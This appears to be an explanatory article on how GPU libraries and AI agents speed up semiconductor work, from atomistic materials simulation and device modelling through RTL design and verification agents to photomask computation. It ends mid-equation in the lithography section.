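The layers around the gate show the problem best. The gate is the electrode that switches a transistor on and off, and an insulator separates it from the silicon channel that carries the current. Chipmakers once made this insulator from silicon dioxide alone, but at a thickness of about a nanometre too many electrons tunnelled through it. They now rely mostly on hafnium oxide, which gives the gate the same control over the channel with a layer about five times as thick. In the latest transistors, called gate-all-around, the gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon on every side. Nvidia says the stack packs five materials into about one ten-thousandth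 of the width of a human hair. That is roughly 10 nanometres, or 2 nanometres per material. At this scale, one missing oxygen atom can trap an electron and change the voltage at which the transistor switches. Futurum Group's *Applied Materials Arms Chipmakers for the GAA Era With Angstrom-Class Tools* counts more than 500 process steps in making such a transistor, many with tolerances close to the size of an atom.

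Testing a new material in the laboratory means finding a way to make it, buying the ingredients and handling any that are toxic. Some of the most important properties are also hard to measure, such as the energy levels of defects or the energy barrier between two layers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Revolutionizing Semiconductor Development With GPU-Enhanced Atomistic Modeling*, an article by the software company Synopsys, gives these as reasons to simulate materials first and make only the promising ones. Engineers can also move a single atom in a simulation to see what changes, and use the results as input for simulations of whole transistors.

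### Density functional theory

Quantum mechanics can in principle predict a material's properties from the types and positions of its atoms. The wave function, which is the exact description of the material's electrons, depends on the three coordinates of every electron at once. Seven silicon atoms have 98 electrons, so with only ten grid points per coordinate, their wave function would have 10²⁹⁴ values, far more than any computer could store.

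Density functional theory (DFT) avoids this by working with the electron density n(r), the number of electrons per unit volume at each point r. The density depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density of a material in its lowest-energy state determines its energy. Programs usually divide the energy of the electrons into four parts:

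E[n] = Tₛ[n] + ∫ v(r) n(r) dr + E_H[n] + E_xc[n]

Tₛ is the kinetic energy that the electrons would have if they did not interact. The second term is their attraction to the atomic nuclei, whose potential is v, and E_H is the electric repulsion within the electron cloud. E_xc contains the remaining quantum effects. Nobody has a practical exact formula for E_xc, so every DFT program uses an approximation. The faster approximations give about half the measured value for silicon's band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. More elaborate ones largely correct this but take much longer to compute.

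The program starts from a guess at the density and calculates the potential that each electron would feel. It then solves an equation for the electrons' individual wave functions, ψᵢ:

H[n] ψᵢ = εᵢ ψᵢ

The sum of |ψᵢ|² over all occupied states gives a new density. The program repeats the cycle until the density stops changing, then calculates the energy.

To solve the equation, the program builds each ψᵢ from M simple functions, which turns H into an M × M table of numbers. Standard methods for solving this matrix equation take a number of operations proportional to M³. Since M grows in proportion to the number of atoms, doubling the number of atoms multiplies the run time by eight. If a calculation with 200 atoms takes five days, one with 400 takes 40 days and one with 800 takes 320 days. The cubic rule is common but not universal, because other steps can take most of the time in small systems,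 and some programs for large systems save work by ignoring the weak influence of distant atoms. Nvidia's *Building Custom Atomistic Simulation Workflows for Chemistry and Materials Science* puts the practical limit of methods such as DFT at a few hundred atoms.

### What cuEST speeds up

Nvidia's cuEST (CUDA Electronic Structure Theory) library runs the most demanding parts of a DFT calculation on GPUs. It is for programs that build the wave functions from Gaussians, bell-shaped functions centred on the atoms. These programs calculate the electric repulsion between huge numbers of pairs of small charge clouds. Most of these calculations are independent, so a GPU can do many at once. Existing chemistry programs can call cuEST for the demanding steps and keep the rest of their code.

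At Applied Materials, simulations that took five days on 64 CPU cores now take about two hours on one B200, a GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia puts the speed-up at about 55 times. It also says that searches for reaction paths, which used to take hundreds of cores more than a week, now finish in hours. Nvidia reports that TSMC's chemistry simulations run 50 times faster on average, but it does not name the hardware being compared.

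Other comparisons produced smaller gains. Synopsys has connected cuEST to QuantumATK, its program for simulating atoms. According to GamesBeat's *Synopsys builds hardware-accelerated agentic AI stack with Nvidia*, early results at Applied Materials show a potential 30-fold speed-up over open-source software on CPUs. An earlier test on disordered structures of about 25,000 atoms showed an eightfold speed-up. Synopsys's own measurements show speed-ups ranging from about fivefold to more than tenfold.

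| Calculation | CPU side | GPU side | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, DFT with cuEST | 64 cores, model not stated | One B200 | About 55 |
| TSMC, chemistry simulations with cuEST | Not stated | Not stated | 50 on average |
| Applied Materials, QuantumATK with cuEST | Open-source software | Not stated | Potentially 30 |
| Applied Materials, about 25,000 atoms | Multi-core CPUs | Number not stated | 8 |
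| Synopsys, QuantumATK with 8,000 to 25,000 atoms | Not stated | Not stated | About 5 to more than 10 |

These figures come from different programs, materials and approximations, so they can't be used to rank the tools. The speedups also depend on the baseline. Some server processors have more than 64 cores, so Applied Materials compared one of Nvidia's most powerful GPUs with no more than one CPU's worth of cores. If an hour on the B200 costs five times as much as an hour on the 64 cores, the 55-fold speedup makes the calculation only 11 times cheaper. Software also differs in how well it uses a CPU, and Nvidia doesn't name the program that ran on the 64 cores.

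Because computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, a machine that is 55 times faster can handle only about 3.8 times as many atoms in the same five days. A block of material with that many atoms is less than 1.6 times as long in each direction. The Synopsys simulations reached up to 25,000 atoms partly because some of them used simpler methods than full DFT, or fewer functions per atom. cuEST therefore helps chipmakers mainly by letting them test many more candidate materials, in simulations of about the same size as before.

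### Learning the forces between atoms

DFT gives the energy of one arrangement of atoms. To see how a film grows or how heat spreads through it, engineers must follow the atoms as they move. Molecular dynamics does this in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. At each step, the program calculates the force on every atom and moves the atoms accordingly. A nanosecond of simulated time takes a million steps, and running DFT at each one is feasible only for very small systems.

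The older alternative is a classical force field, a set of fixed formulas that treat bonds roughly as springs and atoms as charged balls. De Alwis, Mayer and colleagues (2026), mostly at the Belgian research centre imec, describe these force fields as efficient and widely applicable, but less accurate where the chemistry is varied or atoms react. Many of them fix in advance which atoms are bonded, so they cannot simulate a bond breaking.

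A machine-learned interatomic potential replaces the formulas with a neural network or another flexible function. It is a surrogate for DFT, trained on the energies and forces that DFT gives for thousands of small structures. Most such potentials calculate the total energy as a sum over atoms:

E = Σᵢ e(surroundings of atom i)

The same network computes e for every atom of an element from the types and positions of the neighbours within a certain distance. *Making Room for AI* (2026) explains that the energy of a classical force field can also be divided among atoms, if each atom receives half of the energy of every pair it belongs to. Because an atom has about the same number of neighbours in a large block as in a small one, doubling the number of atoms only doubles the run time.

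The force on atom i is the negative gradient of the energy with respect to its position:

Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ

The gradient points in the direction in which the energy rises fastest, so the minus sign means that the force pushes the atom toward lower energy. For example, if two atoms a distance d apart have energy ½k(d − d₀)², the force along the line between them is −k(d − d₀), which pulls them together when d is greater than d₀ and pushes them apart when it is smaller. Software can calculate the gradient of a neural network exactly by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in turn. Forces derived this way are consistent with the energy, which helps keep the total energy constant during a long simulation. They also make training more efficient, because a DFT calculation on 200 atoms supplies one energy but 600 force components, three per atom.

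Synopsys reports that learned potentials run 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than DFT with almost the same accuracy. In its example, DFT took 21,500 hours to simulate 270 atoms, while a learned potential took seven hours for 6,144 atoms, both on CPUs. The article gives the speed-up as about 120,000 times, but these figures imply about 70,000 per atom, so the two runs probably also differed in simulated time. On four GPUs, a potential for cobalt disilicide, a material used for electrical contacts, simulated nearly 200,000 atoms at about ten steps per second, or just under a nanosecond of simulated time per day. Depositing a film takes seconds or minutes, so even this simulation can show only individual events on the surface.

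The speed-up also excludes the DFT runs that produce the training data. If a potential needs 5,000 of them and then replaces a million in one nanosecond of simulation, it cuts the number of DFT calculations by a factor of 200. That is a larger saving than most surrogates for etching offer, because the potential replaces a DFT calculation at every time step.

### Where learned potentials fail

Like other surrogates, a potential is reliable only near its training data, and it is easy to generate large numbers of perfect crystals for training. Atoms at a surface have no neighbours on one side, and atoms next to a defect may have broken bonds or bonds of unusual length. When a gas molecule splits on an oxide surface, its atoms pass through strained, high-energy positions so briefly that a simulation of the material at rest would almost never include them. A potential can therefore have a low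 average error on crystals and still predict the wrong reaction rate. Reaction rates depend exponentially on the energy barrier, so at room temperature an error of 0.1 electronvolts in the barrier changes the rate by a factor of nearly 50.

Nvidia acknowledges that potentials which learn electric forces only from an atom's immediate surroundings systematically underestimate their long-range effects. These potentials lose accuracy in binding energies and at interfaces between materials, both of which matter in a gate stack. One of Nvidia's programming examples limits the neighbourhood to 5 ångströms, or half a nanometre, which in crystalline silicon includes 28 other atoms. Charges interact over much greater distances. In silicon dioxide, two single charges a nanometre apart still have an interaction energy of about 0.37 electronvolts, some 14 times the typical thermal energy at room temperature.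 Networks that pass information from neighbour to neighbour can reach beyond the cutoff, but only by a few steps.

Errors in DFT also carry over. Standard forms of DFT do not consistently include the weak attraction between unbonded atoms, which helps hold molecules on a surface. Programs often add a correction for each pair of atoms. Nvidia's version of this correction leaves out the effects of groups of three atoms, so it tends to overestimate the attraction.

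Learned potentials can still be useful for surfaces and defects, but engineers need training data for the particular case. QuantumATK, for example, lets users train a potential for a specific interface or surface process. To do so, they have to run DFT on structures with the right defects and half-completed reactions, so they need some idea of what will happen before they simulate it.

### ALCHEMI and cuPotential

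Nvidia announced ALCHEMI (AI Lab for Chemistry and Materials Innovation), its collection of tools for simulations with learned potentials, at the Supercomputing conference in 2024. ALCHEMI supplies the software around the potential, not a single potential that suits every material, which Nvidia says does not exist. Much of this software used to run on CPUs while the GPU waited for data.

Its lowest layer, Toolkit-Ops, finds each atom's neighbours and calculates long-range forces. The Toolkit above it moves the atoms and, according to its documentation, accepts any learned potential. The top layer is a set of ready-made services that companies can run in the cloud. Nvidia's *From Materials Simulation to Experimental Astronomy* describes two of them, one that finds the most stable structure of each material and another that simulates its motion. Both work on large batches, which matters because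 one small molecule occupies only a fraction of a GPU. Orbital, which develops AI models of materials, got a speedup of about 1.7 times from Toolkit-Ops on large systems and about 33 times on batches of small ones.

Nvidia presented cuPotential in October as a library for AI agents. The technical description that Nvidia (2026) published a month later covers a more specific task, calculating long-range forces in simulations with classical force fields. This is the slowest part of many such simulations. A box of 400,000 atoms contains 80 billion pairs, and the electric interaction between two charges weakens too slowly with distance for programs to ignore distant pairs. Programs also usually surround the box with endless copies of itself to avoid artificial edges, which adds more pairs.

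The usual solution, particle mesh Ewald, has been the leading method for more than thirty years, according to *Kernel Design in Particle Mesh Ewald Methods* (2026). It splits the interaction, which is proportional to 1/r at a distance r, into two parts. In the classic version these are:

1/r = erfc(αr)/r + erf(αr)/r

The function erfc falls quickly towards zero, so the first part is negligible beyond a certain distance and the program adds it up only for nearby pairs. The second part, which uses erf = 1 − erfc, is smooth enough to calculate on a grid. The program spreads each charge over nearby grid points and uses a fast Fourier transform to break the result into waves. It multiplies each wave by a known factor, transforms back and works out the force on each atom. The amount of computation then grows only slightly faster than the number of atoms. The constant α sets how much of the calculation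 falls in each part.

Better functions for splitting and spreading allow a coarser grid or a shorter cutoff at the same accuracy. They also need to be smooth, because a small jump in the force whenever an atom crosses a boundary makes the total energy drift over millions of steps. Nvidia developed new functions for cuPotential with two American research organisations, D. E. Shaw Research and the Flatiron Institute. According to the AI-generated summary above Nvidia's post, systems of 24,000 to 400,000 atoms run two to just over three times faster, with several hundred times less energy drift than with default settings. 24/7 Wall St. reports the same two- to threefold range and adds that the earlier software was already optimised for GPUs. This is a stricter comparison than one with CPUs, which helps explain why the speed-up is so much smaller than for cuEST.

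ALCHEMI's Toolkit-Ops and cuPotential both include particle mesh Ewald, but they suit different software. ALCHEMI works within PyTorch, which many researchers use to build neural networks, while cuPotential has an interface in the older language C for established simulation programs. Nvidia provides a plug-in for one of these, OpenMM, which researchers use mainly for biological molecules. The summary likewise assesses the energy drift against the needs of biomolecular simulation, so its figures are weak evidence about simulations of a reacting oxide surface. An AI agent would probably use cuPotential indirectly, by setting up and running a program that calls it. Nvidia has described coding agents that do similar work with the ALCHEMI Toolkit, though it still leaves the researcher to decide what to simulate and whether the result makes physical sense.

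### Solving the equations of a transistor

A whole transistor contains too many atoms for DFT, so engineers usually simulate it as a continuous material. They take properties such as defect energies from atomic simulations or measurements and calculate how electrons flow through the device. The standard equations combine Poisson's equation, which also appears in plasma simulation, with a balance equation for the electrons and another for the holes, the gaps that missing electrons leave in the silicon. The current density of the electrons has two parts:

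Jₙ = −qμn∇φ + qD∇n

The first is the drift of electrons in the electric field, and the second is their diffusion from crowded regions to emptier ones. Here n is the density of electrons, φ the electric potential, q the elementary charge, μ the electrons' mobility and D their diffusion coefficient. Modeling the smallest transistors also requires quantum corrections or a full quantum simulation of the current.

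The equations are nonlinear because φ affects n and n affects φ. The program therefore starts with a guess, x, and calculates by how much it violates the equations, F(x). It approximates them by straight lines near the guess and solves for a correction, Δx:

A Δx = −F(x)

It repeats this until the correction is negligible. With a million mesh points and three unknowns at each, A has three million rows and nine trillion entries, which would fill 72 terabytes. But if each point depends directly only on itself and six neighbours, each row has at most 21 nonzero entries, and storing only those takes about half a gigabyte. Computing a curve of current against voltage with 50 points and six corrections per point requires solving such a system 300 times.

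The cuDSS library solves these systems directly, by elimination. For example, given the equations 2x + y = 5 and 4x + 5y = 13, subtracting twice the first from the second leaves 3y = 3, so y is 1 and x is 2. In a large sparse system, each subtraction can turn zeros into non-zero entries, which take up memory and time. A direct solver therefore first looks for an order of elimination that creates few of them. It then carries out the elimination, stores the result as two triangular matrices, and uses them to compute the unknowns. The positions of the non-zero entries stay the same throughout a simulation on a fixed mesh, so the program needs to find the order only once. Many parts of the elimination are independent, so a GPU can process them at the same time.

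Simulations of very large three-dimensional devices can exceed a GPU's memory because of the new entries. Nvidia's more recent cuISS library, which IT-Online lists among the additions to the company's agent software, instead improves an approximate solution step by step. Such iterative methods need less memory but can converge slowly, or not at all, when the equations are badly conditioned.

Costa's *Semiconductor Industry Accelerates Design Manufacturing With NVIDIA Blackwell and CUDA-X* names cuDSS as one of the libraries that improve device simulation. Applied Materials' program Ginestra connects defects in a material with the behaviour of the finished transistor. In a transistor whose gate covers 1,000 square nanometres and whose insulator is electrically equivalent to 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide, one electron trapped where the insulator meets the channel shifts the switching voltage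 by about 5 millivolts. Transistors of the same design have different numbers of defects in different places, and more defects can form with use, so engineers need many simulations to predict how much transistors will vary and how long they will last.

Ginestra runs up to ten times faster with cuDSS than with CPUs alone, and Nvidia says engineers can now run thousands of virtual experiments. Nvidia doesn't make clear whether this speedup applies to the linear algebra or to the whole simulation. If solving the linear system takes 80 per cent of the run time and becomes ten times faster, the whole simulation runs only 3.6 times faster. The whole simulation could run ten times faster only if the linear algebra had taken at least 90 per cent of the time, which is plausible for large three-dimensional devices. The accuracy of the results still depends on the defect data, which come partly from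 measurements and partly from simulations of atoms.

### Short formulas for circuit designers

Circuit designers cannot use a device simulation for every transistor. Simulating 10,000 transistors over 100,000 time steps, with three corrections per step, requires three billion calculations of a transistor's current. These would take about 5,700 years at one minute each, compared with 50 minutes at one microsecond each.

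Designers therefore use a compact model, a set of short formulas that gives a transistor's currents and charges from the voltages at its terminals. The simplest textbook version, for a transistor that is fully on, is:

I = ½ μC (W/L)(V_G − V_T)²

W and L are the width and length of the channel, C is the capacitance of the gate per unit area, V_G is the gate voltage and V_T is the voltage at which the transistor switches on. Models for modern transistors add leakage, temperature, electrical resistance and many other effects, and can have hundreds of parameters. Engineers measure or simulate transistors of various sizes at many voltages and temperatures, then adjust the parameters until the formulas match the results. This is slow because one parameter often affects several curves, so improving the fit in one place can spoil it in another. The current also varies by a factor of a million or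 more between off and on, so a fit that looks excellent at high currents may be useless for predicting leakage.

Alsemy, a South Korean company, uses PhysicsNeMo and Nvidia's GPUs to automate this work. Nvidia says that Alsemy has cut device modelling from months to minutes while keeping the accuracy that makers of advanced chips require, but it gives no error figures and does not say which steps now take minutes. Those steps almost certainly exclude making and measuring the test transistors. If, for example, a three-month project consists of two months of fitting and one of measuring and checking, reducing the fitting to minutes would make the whole project about three times faster.

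Nvidia calls Alsemy's method "physics-informed AI", a term that usually means building known laws into a neural network or its training. A transistor model needs such constraints. For example, the current must be zero when there is no voltage across the channel, and the model must not create or destroy charge. The model's slopes matter as well as its values, because circuit simulators use them to correct their estimates. A network can match every measured point closely and still wiggle between them, which may stop the simulator from converging or make it calculate the wrong gain for an amplifier.

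Fast fitting is most useful while a manufacturing process is still changing. Each change to the transistor requires a new compact model before designers can tell whether it makes their circuits faster or more power-efficient. If the new model takes minutes instead of months, the chipmaker can compare how several versions of a transistor affect circuits before choosing one. Designers also start work on chips before the process is finished, using early models based partly on simulation, and they may have to revise their circuits when measurements from wafers arrive.

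## Designing and checking the chip

A compact model describes one transistor, but an advanced processor has billions. Engineers therefore group transistors into standard cells, small reusable blocks such as logic gates and one-bit memories. They use compact models to simulate how fast each cell switches and how much power it draws. EDA software then builds most of the chip's logic from these cells.

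### From a specification to a layout

The specification lists what the chip must do, how fast it must do it, and how much power it can use. Architects divide the chip into blocks, and engineers write RTL code for each. The code defines which values the block stores in its registers and how it computes the next ones. A synthesis program turns the code into a network of standard cells. Engineers then fix the positions of the largest parts, such as memories, and placement software arranges millions of cells around them.

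The software tries to keep connected cells close together, because long wires are slow and waste power. A common estimate of the total wire length is:

L = Σ [(max x − min x) + (max y − min y)]

The sum runs over all the connections, and x and y are the coordinates of the cells each one joins. Packing cells too tightly would leave no room for the wires, so the software also limits how many can share an area. Routing software then draws the wires on a stack of metal layers.

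A signal has to leave one register, pass through the logic and reach the next register before the clock ticks again:

t_register + t_logic + t_wire + t_setup ≤ T

Here t_setup is how early the signal must arrive at the second register, and T is the time between ticks, which is 500 picoseconds at 2 gigahertz. If the four delays are 40, 350, 70 and 20 picoseconds, the total is 480 and the path works, but if crowding forces the wire into a detour that adds 40 picoseconds, the total rises to 520 and the path fails. Engineers can move the cells, use faster ones or rewrite the RTL code to spread the calculation over two ticks. Rewriting it means repeating synthesis, placement and much of the checking.

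### Which checks are exact

Verification, which confirms that the design behaves as intended, is the longest stage of Nvidia's design work, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, a report on a March 2026 talk by the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally. It takes so long because nobody can test every case. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. A processor also has memory, so its response depends on earlier inputs too.

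Engineers therefore simulate the RTL code on selected inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. They track coverage, which is the share of the code, or of a list of planned situations, that the tests have exercised. High coverage doesn't guarantee a correct design, because a test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault. The other main checks need no test inputs, but each has limits.

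| Check | What the software compares | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Outputs with expected outputs | Choice of tests |
| Formal property check | All possible behaviour with a stated rule | Choice of rules and assumptions |
| Equivalence check | RTL code with the network of cells | Correctness of the RTL code |
| Timing analysis | Delay of each path with the clock period | Accuracy of the delay models |
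| Design-rule check | Layout with the fab's geometric rules | Completeness of the rules |
| Layout-versus-schematic check | Layout with the network of cells | Correctness of the network |

A formal property check is a mathematical proof, and it can run out of time or memory on a large block, so engineers usually reserve it for small, critical blocks and simulate the chip as a whole.

An error that reaches the finished chip is hard to trace and expensive to fix. In a simulation, engineers can inspect every signal at every clock tick and correct the code the same day, but in a finished chip they see only the outputs and whatever the built-in debugging circuits record. After finding the cause, they must change the design, repeat the checks, pay for new masks and wait months for new wafers. If the correction affects only the wiring, the fab can reuse the masks for the transistor layers. Chips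 already made may be worthless unless software can avoid the fault.

### Earlier AI tools for cells and circuits

Nvidia first applied AI to narrow design tasks whose results software could check. NVCell, presented in 2021, draws the layouts of standard cells. Nvidia has to redo 2,500 to 3,000 of these whenever it moves to a new manufacturing process. A genetic algorithm proposes layouts by varying and combining earlier ones. A reinforcement learning agent then removes violations of the fab's rules, such as wires that run too close together. It learns by trial and error, receiving a reward for each violation it clears and a small penalty for each step. Dally said the job used to take eight engineers about ten months and now takes one GPU a night, and that the cells match or beat the human designs in size, power and speed. Nvidia saves those 80 or so months of engineers' time only when it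 moves to a new process.

PrefixRL followed in 2022 and designs arithmetic circuits such as adders. The slow part of addition is the carry, which may have to travel from the lowest bit to the highest. At each position, g records whether the two bits produce a carry themselves, and p whether they pass on one from below. Two neighbouring groups of positions, H above L, combine as follows:

G = G_H OR (P_H AND G_L)

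P = P_H AND P_L

An adder can group the bit positions in many different ways and always get the same sum. Adding 64 bits one position at a time needs few gates but takes 63 steps, while a tree takes only six levels but needs more gates and wiring. PrefixRL searches these arrangements for one that is fast enough and uses little area and power, and it can safely try unusual ones because they all add correctly. One of its 64-bit adders takes up 25 per cent less area than the equivalent from standard design software. This result applies to only one kind of circuit, and an adder is a tiny part of a GPU.

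ChipNeMo (2023) was a language model for Nvidia's engineers. The company further trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 on its internal documents and design code to answer questions about its hardware, write short scripts and summarise bug reports. The resulting models matched or outperformed a general model five times their size on a range of chip-design tasks.

Placement is harder to judge, as a dispute over Google's work shows. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement learning agent could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. A group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and reported in 2023 that commercial software and an older search technique generally did better. The group also found that Google's agent benefited from starting positions computed by commercial software. Google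 replied that the group had skipped the agent's training on earlier chips, used far less computing power and stopped training too soon. Google also said it had used the method for several generations of its own AI processors. Production use proves that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not that they beat the alternatives. Testing that would require giving each method the same design, the same starting information and a comparable computing budget, then comparing the chips after routing.

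### How an agent debugs a circuit

NVCell and PrefixRL each do one job, whereas agents based on language models can work from a written specification. *ACE-RTL* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from Nvidia that writes and repairs RTL code. One of its tasks was a circuit that measures the interval between a clock signal's edges and raises an alarm when the timing is too irregular.

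ACE-RTL uses two language models. The first, which Nvidia trained on 1.7 million examples of hardware code, writes RTL code from the specification. A free simulator compiles the code, runs the tests and logs any differences between the expected and actual signals. The second model, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, uses the log, the specification and the code to suggest what went wrong. A control program adds this diagnosis to a record of earlier attempts, and the first model tries again, up to 30 times.

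With the clock monitor, the agent made early progress and then got stuck. Each rewrite of the code repeated the same mistake of checking for irregular timing before measuring one full interval. The control program detected the recurring failure, discarded the code and started again with notes on the cause. After two restarts, the agent fixed the circuit by adding a flag that delays the check until the first interval is complete.

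The tests exposed the mistake because they included a case where it affected the output. If the first edge had always arrived exactly on time after the circuit was switched on, the faulty version could have passed every test, even if the tests ran every line of the code. A formal tool could rule out this fault for all possible inputs by proving that the alarm stays off until the circuit has measured a full interval. Engineers would also need a rule for when the alarm must come on, because a circuit whose alarm never comes on would satisfy the first rule.

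### What the benchmark scores mean

Deng and colleagues tested ACE-RTL on 262 of the 783 problems in CVDP, a benchmark introduced in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025). Verilog is a common language for RTL code, and some of the benchmark's problems involve writing tests. ACE-RTL solved 233 of the 262. Claude 4 Sonnet alone solved 123, with five attempts at each problem but no feedback from the simulator. MAGE, an earlier agent that also used Claude 4 Sonnet and did get feedback, solved 133, so feedback alone doesn't explain the improvement. Deng and colleagues mainly credit ACE-RTL's record of earlier attempts, which MAGE lacks. Running five copies of ACE-RTL at once and stopping when one succeeded cut the average number of rounds from 11.3 to 4.1 and increased the amount of text the models processed by only 12 per cent.

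Four months later, three of the same Nvidia researchers and a colleague reported an agent that completed every problem in nine CVDP categories (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*). The categories include writing test inputs, checkers that judge a circuit's outputs, and formal rules. The agent used OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.3 and could continue for as many rounds as it needed, keeping each version that passed the tests and logging each failure. In the category for completing unfinished code, 3 per cent of the problems passed after the first round, and the last problem took 82 rounds.

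Both agents could run the benchmark's tests after each attempt, and the same tests decided whether they had succeeded. The scores therefore measure how well an agent can satisfy a good set of tests that already exists. On a real project, someone has to write the tests first. When ACE-RTL worked on a data decoder, for example, the specification was unclear about how the circuit should align the data, and the agent worked it out from the tests' expected outputs. Without those outputs, engineers would have had to ask whoever wrote the specification.

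An agent that writes both the code and the tests could misread the specification and make the same mistake in both, so the tests would pass. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) describes a stricter way to grade solutions, by proving them equivalent to a reference design. That works for a benchmark, but a new block has no reference design. Benchmarks also differ from real work in the circuits they contain. *Veri-Sure* (2026) reviewed the 156 problems in an older benchmark and found too few of the circuit types that dominate real projects, such as controllers for communication protocols. Yu and colleagues say their perfect score does not mean that AI has solved chip design, and they name verification quality as one of the main remaining bottlenecks.

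### Nvidia's tools of July 2026

At the Design Automation Conference in July, Nvidia offered ACE-RTL with its own open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, replacing the earlier models. IT-Online reports that the combination leads among open models on CVDP's coding tasks. A company can run Nemotron on its own computers and train it further on its own designs, so it doesn't have to send unreleased RTL code to an outside service, which few chipmakers want to do. Developers can use the model with agent software from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. The physics libraries that Nvidia added to its Agent Toolkit are for other tasks, such as calculating how a finished package heats up.

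Agents that test every attempt also need a lot of simulation, and GPUs are of limited help with logic simulation. Each clock tick depends on the one before, and only some of the circuit's signals change each time, so the work is hard to divide evenly among thousands of arithmetic units. Nvidia says that logic simulation, formal verification and parts of the layout work still depend on fast individual CPU cores, so it is moving its own design work to Vera, its 88-core CPU. In early tests, Synopsys's simulator VCS and Cadence's formal verification program Jasper ran up to 1.5 times as fast on selected tasks. Burt (2026) reports in *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* that the comparison was with AMD's Epyc processors. ChannelLife notes that Nvidia did not disclose the full range of tasks it tested.

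Simulating a circuit's voltages and currents requires solving large systems of equations, much like the transistor simulations described earlier, and GPUs are good at that. In the same month, Synopsys (2026) reported that its program PrimeSim ran about 18 times faster with Nvidia's GPUs than on CPUs alone. Designers use such programs to simulate analogue circuits and measure the speed of standard cells, but simulating a whole processor this way would take far too long.

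### Synopsys's agents and Autopilot

Synopsys also demonstrated a verification agent in July that it built with Nvidia's Agent Toolkit and Nemotron. A coordinating agent breaks the specification into goals and assigns them to specialised agents. The specialised agents draw up a test plan, run the tests, look for situations the tests missed and trace the causes of failures, then repeat the cycle. Synopsys says this produces verified RTL code up to 50 times faster, with 20 per cent more coverage.

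A 50-fold speed-up would turn 200 hours of work into four. Synopsys describes the baseline only as "traditional verification workflows" without its agents. It doesn't name the design, its size or the number of engineers, or say whether the speed-up applies to people's time or the computer's. The coverage figure is also ambiguous, since a 20 per cent improvement on 75 per cent could mean 90 or 95 per cent. By the standard that the placement dispute suggests, the demonstration is promising but doesn't amount to a measured comparison.

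A day later, Synopsys gave a much smaller figure for a narrower task. In early evaluations, an agent that finds and fixes the causes of failed tests shortened the debugging cycle by 25 to 40 per cent, a speed-up of 1.3 to 1.7 times. Synopsys developed it with Microsoft, and AMD is evaluating Synopsys's agents for its next products. If debugging takes half of a verification schedule, a 40 per cent cut shortens the schedule by a fifth.

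On 28 September Synopsys combined its agents in a platform called Autopilot, which includes agents for verification, layout, analogue circuits and manufacturing. Synopsys says the layout agent coordinates placement, routing and the correction of timing and design-rule errors. The company repeated the figures of 50 times and 20 per cent for verification and added a productivity gain of up to 30 per cent. If that means output per engineer, a team could do 13 months' work in ten. Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Expands Agentic AI Across Semiconductor Design With AgentEngineer and Autopilot* reports more than 50 current customer projects and says Synopsys plans general availability for the end of 2026. Design & Reuse's *Inside Synopsys’ AgentEngineer* says customers can set checkpoints in the agents' work. A checkpoint after the test plan would be sensible, because an engineer could catch a misread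 specification before the agent builds on it.

Synopsys does not depend on Nvidia's models. Autopilot also works with models from customers and other suppliers, and on 30 September Synopsys and OpenAI announced a multi-year partnership and a model for chip design, GPT-Synopsys. Siemens launched a competing product, the Fuse EDA AI Agent, in March. Siemens presents it as a single layer that coordinates the tools used from RTL code to sign-off, which often come from several suppliers. Cadence introduced its own agent for design and verification in February.

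### Designing a whole chip from a prompt

Dally said in March that he would like to ask an AI model for a new GPU and go skiing for a couple of days while it worked, but he called this a distant goal. His group of about 300 researchers is working to shorten verification. Nvidia's engineers are already using Vera to design its successor, Rosa, due in 2028.

Agents have come closer with simpler processors. In April a start-up reported that its agent had designed a complete CPU from a specification of 219 words. The processor runs at 1.48 gigahertz and roughly matches an Intel Celeron laptop chip from 2011. The start-up checked it in simulation but did not have it made.

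## Preparing the masks

Once a layout has passed its checks, engineers turn each layer into a photomask. Nvidia's H100 processor needs 89 photomasks, and Electronic Design reported in 2023 that ordinary servers took up to half a month to compute each one. Nvidia (2024) estimates that a typical set of masks takes 30 million CPU hours or more, enough to occupy 40,000 processors for a month.

### Why a copy of the layout prints badly

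A scanner shines light of a single wavelength on the mask and focuses the resulting image on the wafer, usually at a quarter of the size. The edges on the mask scatter the light, and fine details such as sharp corners scatter it at the widest angles. The scanner's optics collect light only up to a certain angle, so these details never reach the wafer. For a regular pattern of lines, the narrowest line that a scanner can print is:

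R = k₁ λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA (the numerical aperture) describes the range of angles over which the optics collect light, and k₁ depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. At a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, the limit is about 36 nanometres, less than a fifth of the wavelength. For the finest layers, fabs use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. At an aperture of 0.33, the limit is then about 10 nanometres.

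Chipmakers work close to these limits, where line ends shorten, corners become rounded, and a line's width depends on what lies next to it. Vivek Singh, who leads Nvidia's lithography work, told The Next Platform and other media in 2023 that features had become smaller than the wavelength of the light used to print them about 30 years earlier. EUV narrowed the gap but brought other distortions. Its light strikes the mask at an angle, so the raised pattern casts shadows, and each exposure delivers so few photons that the edges of printed features vary at random.

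### The correction loop

Optical proximity correction (OPC) cuts the outline of every shape into short segments and moves them until a simulation prints the right pattern. Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*, describe a version that Nvidia and imec tested on real wafers. The program first calculates the brightness I at each point r of the wafer:

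I(r) = Σₖ wₖ |(O ⊗ Φₖ)(r)|²

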